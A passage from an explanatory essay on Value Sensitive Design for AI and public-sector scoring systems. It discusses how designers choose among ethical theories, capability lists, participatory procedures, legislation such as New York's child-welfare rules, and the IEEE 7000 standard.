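But designers who examine values need a standard to judge them by. In slides published by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, van de Poel lists five possible sources: the designers' own values, stakeholders' values, a moral theory, an authoritative body such as the European Union's expert group on AI, and an AI system that elicits values. He considers each one unsatisfactory on its own because, for example, designers have blind spots and stakeholders disagree.

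Alan Borning (one of VSD's founders) and Michael Muller argued in 2012 that people who write about VSD projects often use a disembodied voice, which hides their own moral assumptions and gives their conclusions more authority than they deserve. An analyst who reports that "the system maximises benefit" may have chosen the sum criterion without telling anyone there was a choice. Jacobs and Huldtgren want teams to declare their moral principles at the start, but few do. In *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, Cociancig and Heuer (2026) reviewed 37 studies that applied VSD to AI and found only two that took their values from an explicit ethical theory.

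### Adding an ethical theory

Jacobs and Huldtgren propose that each team adopt an ethical theory. They think the most general principles, such as the utilitarian principle of utility, are too abstract to guide a designer. They also reject reasoning only from similar cases, because a team needs some principle to decide which similarities matter. They prefer mid-level principles, such as respect for autonomy, each of which creates a duty that holds unless an equal or stronger one conflicts with it. A team makes a principle specific by spelling out who must do what, for whom and when.

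Their main reasons for this preference are that mid-level principles can guide action in a particular field and that people who disagree about fundamental theory often agree on them. A utilitarian and a follower of Kant can both insist on informed consent in medical research.

Neither reason helps much with a scoring system. Once the council has measured wellbeing, the utilitarian principle is specific enough to select X. Even if everyone accepts that the council should help people in need, supporters of the sum, priority and maximin criteria will still choose different options from the same figures. Jacobs and Huldtgren acknowledge that people can weigh mid-level principles differently and that it is unclear how to justify one weighing over another.

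Jacobs developed one version of the proposal in *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (2020). It combines VSD with Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities to which every person is entitled, including good health, bodily integrity, emotional attachments, play, and control over one's political and material environment. Designers ask whether a technology expands these capabilities for people in different circumstances. A fitness tracker, for example, may do little for a woman who cannot safely go out alone in her neighbourhood. Jacobs demonstrates the method on an imaginary therapy chatbot, so the example cannot show how well the method works in practice.

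Critics call Nussbaum's list paternalistic because a philosopher wrote it for everyone else. Jacobs replies that Nussbaum kept the list abstract and open to revision so that citizens could decide what each item means locally. Researchers can also test the list. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit based in-depth interviews on it, then revised it in response to the answers.

The list can rule out some options. If a wellbeing of 2 means that Ruth lacks basic health care, the council has a strong reason to reject X, because Omar's gains do not cancel her entitlement. But if Y and Z would both give her that care, the list gives no reason to choose one over the other. It also doesn't settle whom to help first when a council cannot meet everyone's entitlements. Two people may apply for one flat, one fleeing violence and the other seriously ill, each entitled to what they lack.

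Kozlovski (2022) generalises this criticism in *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design*, arguing that an ethical theory with several basic values recreates the conflict that designers adopted it to resolve. For example, one framework for care robots rests on attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness, and a robot could do well on one and badly on another. Cociancig and Heuer similarly conclude that, in practice, adopting a theory only replaces VSD's list of values with a different list and a way to prioritise it.

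A theory with a single principle could do more to settle the criterion. A utilitarian team would choose the sum criterion, and a prioritarian team would choose the priority criterion, though it would still have to decide how much priority to give. The dispute would then be over which theory to adopt. Jacobs and Huldtgren leave that choice to the practitioners. This may suit a firm designing a chatbot, but a public body's design team has no authority to choose a moral theory for the public.

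### Adding a fair procedure

Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, think VSD lacks a fair way to choose values, not a theory that supplies them. They begin with a drone that the humanitarian organisation WeRobotics flew in the Peruvian Amazon. It carried blood samples and medical supplies between the city of Pucallpa and the remote village of Masisea, more cheaply and with less pollution than the river boats. WeRobotics did not use VSD, but Cenci and Cawthorne applied it afterwards, taking the project's values from WeRobotics' mission statement and the United Nations' development goals.

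Cenci and Cawthorne then redesigned the drone on paper. A combustion engine could make it twice as fast and get samples to the hospital sooner, but would pollute more than the original electric motors. They ranked people's physical welfare first, their material welfare second and the environment third, so they chose the combustion engine. This ranking did not come from VSD. They concluded that a designer needs an "external normative criterion" to get from conflicting values to a definite product.

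Local people had no say in the drone's original design or its redesign. Boat operators stood to lose income, and residents might have preferred roads and bridges. Cenci and Cawthorne also imagine a village where 80 per cent of people depend on the boats for a living, and where a drone could be unacceptable even if it improved health care.

Their solution draws on Amartya Sen's version of the capability approach, in which people decide through public reasoning which capabilities matter. Residents, local businesses, officials and engineers would meet in workshops and agree on a ranking of values before design began. Cenci and Cawthorne argue that this largely avoids the naturalistic fallacy, because people have to defend their values to each other and may change their minds. The engineers could also say straight away which ideas were technically impossible.

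Discussion improves on a survey because Omar would have to explain to Ruth why she should get nothing, and he might find that he couldn't. But a group can agree on something unjust, particularly if the people who would object are absent.

They may also fail to agree. Cenci and Cawthorne cite Sen's example of three children who each claim the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Choosing between the first two is similar to choosing between greatest benefit and greatest need, and Sen argues that impartial people can reasonably support any of the three. Cenci and Cawthorne accept this but expect a shared ranking to emerge "naturally" from small workshops. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test the approach.

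Kozlovski proposes what a group can do when its members disagree, building on Ruth Chang's idea that a community can commit itself when two options are on a par. A society choosing between a more secure nuclear reactor and a more sustainable one, for example, could commit itself to being green, which would give it a reason to choose the second. A commitment counts only when the other reasons don't settle the choice, so a society cannot use one to justify a reactor that is too dangerous. As a rule of thumb, the people who make the commitment should be those the choice affects.

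This gives stakeholders' preferences a legitimate role without treating them as proof of what is right. It fits less well when a choice divides people into winners and losers. Someone who commits to a demanding career bears the burden of her own choice, whereas Ruth bears the burden of the council's choice if it commits itself to option Y, even if she argued for Z throughout.

A procedure, unlike a list of capabilities, can therefore select a criterion if it ends in a vote or some other binding decision, as de Fine Licht and Folland's framework for public administrators does. The chosen criterion has authority if the procedure was fair, though it may still be the wrong one. The procedure also depends on moral assumptions, such as that everyone affected should have a voice, but these are easier to defend to a divided public than a complete theory of justice.

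### Taking the values from law

A public body might avoid the problem by taking its values from legislation, which elected representatives have already approved. Rodriguez, Sankhe and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Justice*, tried this for child welfare in New York State. They applied VSD's value source analysis to the state's laws and regulations to find out what justice already meant in the system before anyone built an AI tool for it.

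The researchers collected 23,298 documents on child welfare policy from across the United States, as the rules stood in 2020. A statistical model grouped words that tended to appear together, which gave the team an initial set of themes. The team then selected 379 New York policies, and an expert and a novice labelled each document by theme. The researchers drew 5,746 excerpts from the themes that dealt most directly with child protection rules, and two senior researchers read these for ideas of justice during 2024. Software then found the 20 excerpts closest in meaning to each idea, and the researchers used them to check and refine their definitions.

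They report 13 principles of justice, although their tables name only 12. The table here gives six of them, with suggestions in the last column for how a designer could use each one.

| Principle | Example from New York's rules | Possible use in an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Certain notices must be in plain language, in English and Spanish | Constraint on how officials explain a score |
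| Autonomy of children | A child must consent to taking part in a trial discharge from care | Constraint that prevents automatic discharge |
| Family members' rights over one another | Parents may have a lawyer of their choice before they sign over custody | Constraint on when officials can act |
| Liberty of faith | Courts should choose guardians of the child's religion when practicable | Constraint with exceptions |
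| Protection from harm | Officials should coordinate interviews so that children do not have to repeat them | Constraint, or a quantity to reduce |
| Wellbeing | Foster families should offer "acceptance, kindness and understanding" | Possible objective, but hard to measure |

The other six are dignity, relationships of care, standards for action, fairness, accountability and equity. Most of the principles would work as constraints.

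Rodriguez and colleagues derive eight guidelines for AI tools from the principles. For example, a tool should define the best outcome as one that strengthens a child's safe relationships, and its developers should have to prove that following its output is the least harmful course. A decision should also leave the child better off than before. They point out that many existing tools assess a child's immediate risk at home but not whether the child would be safer elsewhere. New York's rules therefore give developers a reason to estimate benefit as well as risk.

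### What New York's rules leave undecided

Rodriguez and colleagues use their findings to criticise Birth Match, a system used in New York and some other states. It flags a newborn if a parent has previously lost parental rights or has another child in foster care. In their view, Birth Match serves accountability and protection from harm but neglects family rights, relationships of care and transparency. They also report an earlier finding that the harm it is meant to prevent occurs in less than 1 per cent of high-risk cases.

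If that figure holds for flagged families, fewer than 10 of every 1,000 flagged newborns would suffer this harm, and the state would intervene unnecessarily in at least 990 families. Even if intervention always prevented the harm, an official using the sum criterion could defend the system only by judging one case of harm at least 99 times as bad as one unnecessary intervention. Many people would accept that ratio if the harm were a baby's death. New York's rules require officials to protect children and respect families, but they do not specify the ratio.

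The guidelines have the same gap. Under one of them, developers should restrain the system's tendency towards "type II errors" while protecting the most vulnerable. Statisticians normally use this term for missed cases, but Rodriguez and colleagues appear to mean unnecessary intervention. On either reading, developers have to trade one kind of mistake against the other, and the guideline does not specify the rate.

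The researchers recognise this. They want tools to take account of every principle, and they want toolmakers to be explicit about how they prioritise the principles. They leave a method for settling conflicts to future work. The legal approach therefore rules out some systems without selecting an objective for the rest. A more precise statute could select one, for instance by requiring a service to help the person in greatest need first, but officials would still have to define need.

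The study also covers only one state and leaves out court decisions and federal policy. No parents or children who had been through the system took part, and Rodriguez and colleagues recommend including them in future.

### When the law is contradictory or unjust

New York's principles can contradict each other. Foster carers must respect the religious wishes of a child's parents, while other rules protect the child's own choices. If a teenager leaves her parents' religion, she and her parents could each cite a principle in their favour. Lawyers have ways to work out which rule takes precedence, and courts can settle the matter. A design team should ask for a ruling or an official decision, because a programmer who quietly adjusts a weight would be deciding the dispute without authority.

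An unjust law is a harder problem. Sometimes a higher law corrects it, as the right to private life did with the Dutch SyRI legislation. But a law can be unjust without breaking any higher one, and recognising this requires a standard from outside the law. The missing-theory objection then applies to legislators' values as it did to stakeholders'.

Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the values in policy may be wrong, but warn against building a tool around different ones, because caseworkers treat policy as paramount and will probably ignore a tool that conflicts with it. One proposal was to study families whose cases ended without proof of abuse, to learn what families do well. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that a tool based on family strengths would conflict with the system's emphasis on protection from harm, and would probably fail unless the policy changed too.

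This is a good reason to change the law before the software, but it does little to justify building whatever the law allows. Designers who think a law is unjust can publish their evidence, tell the officials responsible, or refuse the work. VSD can help them gather evidence, since interviews with families may reveal harms that legislators did not foresee. Secretly weakening the system would be harder to justify, because nobody could hold the designers to account.

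### Leaving the decision to someone else

VSD's defenders can also reply that it was not designed to make this decision. Northeastern University's teaching page *What Is VSD* states that "VSD is not a moral framework or system of ethics". Cociancig and Heuer explain that the founders declined to commit to an ethical theory because moral discourse is "rife with disagreement", and that the founders regard this openness as a strength. A team can combine VSD with care ethics for a hospital robot and with a different theory for a benefits office.

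According to this reply, the objection's conclusion is true but doesn't show a fault in VSD. A land survey doesn't determine what a council should build, and no one considers that a defect in surveying. Designers can use VSD to rule out designs that violate important values and leave the choice among the rest to whoever has the authority to make it, as UrbanSim's designers did with city plans.

But a scoring system, unlike a city plan, needs a rule before it can run, and if no one chooses one, a programmer will probably just sort people by score. A VSD team can reduce this risk by showing councillors what each option would do to Ruth, Omar and Joan, reporting the strongest objections to each, and asking for a recorded vote before programming starts. The councillors would then be choosing the criterion, with much better information than they usually have.

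Researchers have not settled what role ethical theory should have in value-sensitive design, or whether the method should commit to a particular ethical framework. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021), which reports the conclusions of a week-long meeting of 41 researchers, lists both among its open questions.

### Designers with little power

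Even a team that knows the right criterion may be unable to use it. The workshop's report concedes that VSD projects and theory "have not directly addressed the issue of power". Many projects have assumed that an organisation's policies or the law would support "doing the right thing". Cenci and Cawthorne add that funders and public authorities usually decide how people will use a technology, whatever its designers intended.

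Approaches to ethical design differ in how much freedom they assume designers have. For example, the review *Ethics and Values in Design* rates this freedom as high in critical technical practice, which encourages designers to question the hidden assumptions of their field and change their working routines. But an analyst at a software supplier may have a fixed contract, a deadline and a client who has already announced the objective. She can choose how clearly the screen explains a score, though probably not whether the score should measure need or benefit.

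Designers also have power over the people they study. Researchers decide which stakeholders to hear, in what order, and what counts as a finding, as noted in the workshop's report. A team that can't change a city's objective can therefore still leave a claimant's complaint out of its report.

Formal consultation doesn't guarantee influence either, as Amsterdam's Participation Council and the US lung committee both found. A public body could guard against this by stating in advance which findings would stop or change a project, and who would have to respond to them publicly. Otherwise, officials can treat the research as advice and ignore inconvenient findings.

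### Box-ticking and the IEEE 7000 standard

Once an organisation requires a form for each value, staff can also come to see completing the form as the goal. Smart Check went through several formal assessments, and its bias analysis still overlooked parents.

Cociancig and Heuer's review gives some grounds for concern about VSD. Of the 37 studies, 21 carried out all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any stage, although repetition is central to the method. Most of the values on the founders' list came more often from researchers and existing literature than from stakeholders. Many studies described turning values into requirements as "translation" without explaining how they did it. This does not prove that the teams applied the method superficially, because authors often leave details out of papers. The review also excluded projects that had modified VSD, which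 may have included some of the more thoughtful ones.

Some researchers think the remedy is a clearer procedure. At the 2016 workshop, a group that included the information systems specialist Sarah Spiekermann called for concrete guidelines for every stage of system design and asked whether organisations might need a "chief value officer". Spiekermann also helped lead work on IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body. Under the standard, a team studies how people will use a system, identifies and ranks the values at stake, turns them into requirements and keeps a record linking each value to its requirements. Teams look for values from the viewpoints of several ethical theories, including utilitarianism, virtue ethics and duty ethics.

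Using several theories makes a team less likely to overlook something, and the record makes its assumptions easier to find, which partly answers Borning and Muller. But utilitarianism and duty ethics can disagree about whether to sacrifice one person's claim for a larger total benefit, and the organisation has to settle this when it ranks the values. An auditor can check from the paperwork that a council made a ranking and followed it, but not whether Ruth should have come before Omar.

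Vienna has used IEEE 7000, so it is a relevant test of whether such a routine suits a city government. A city's adoption of a standard is weak evidence that its services have improved. Better evidence would be a project that officials redesigned or abandoned because of what the process revealed, or a comparison with similar projects that did not use it. Friedman and colleagues recommend that the field collect failed projects as well as successful ones, so that researchers can tell whether a failure came from the method, from unskilled use of it, or from a badly framed project.
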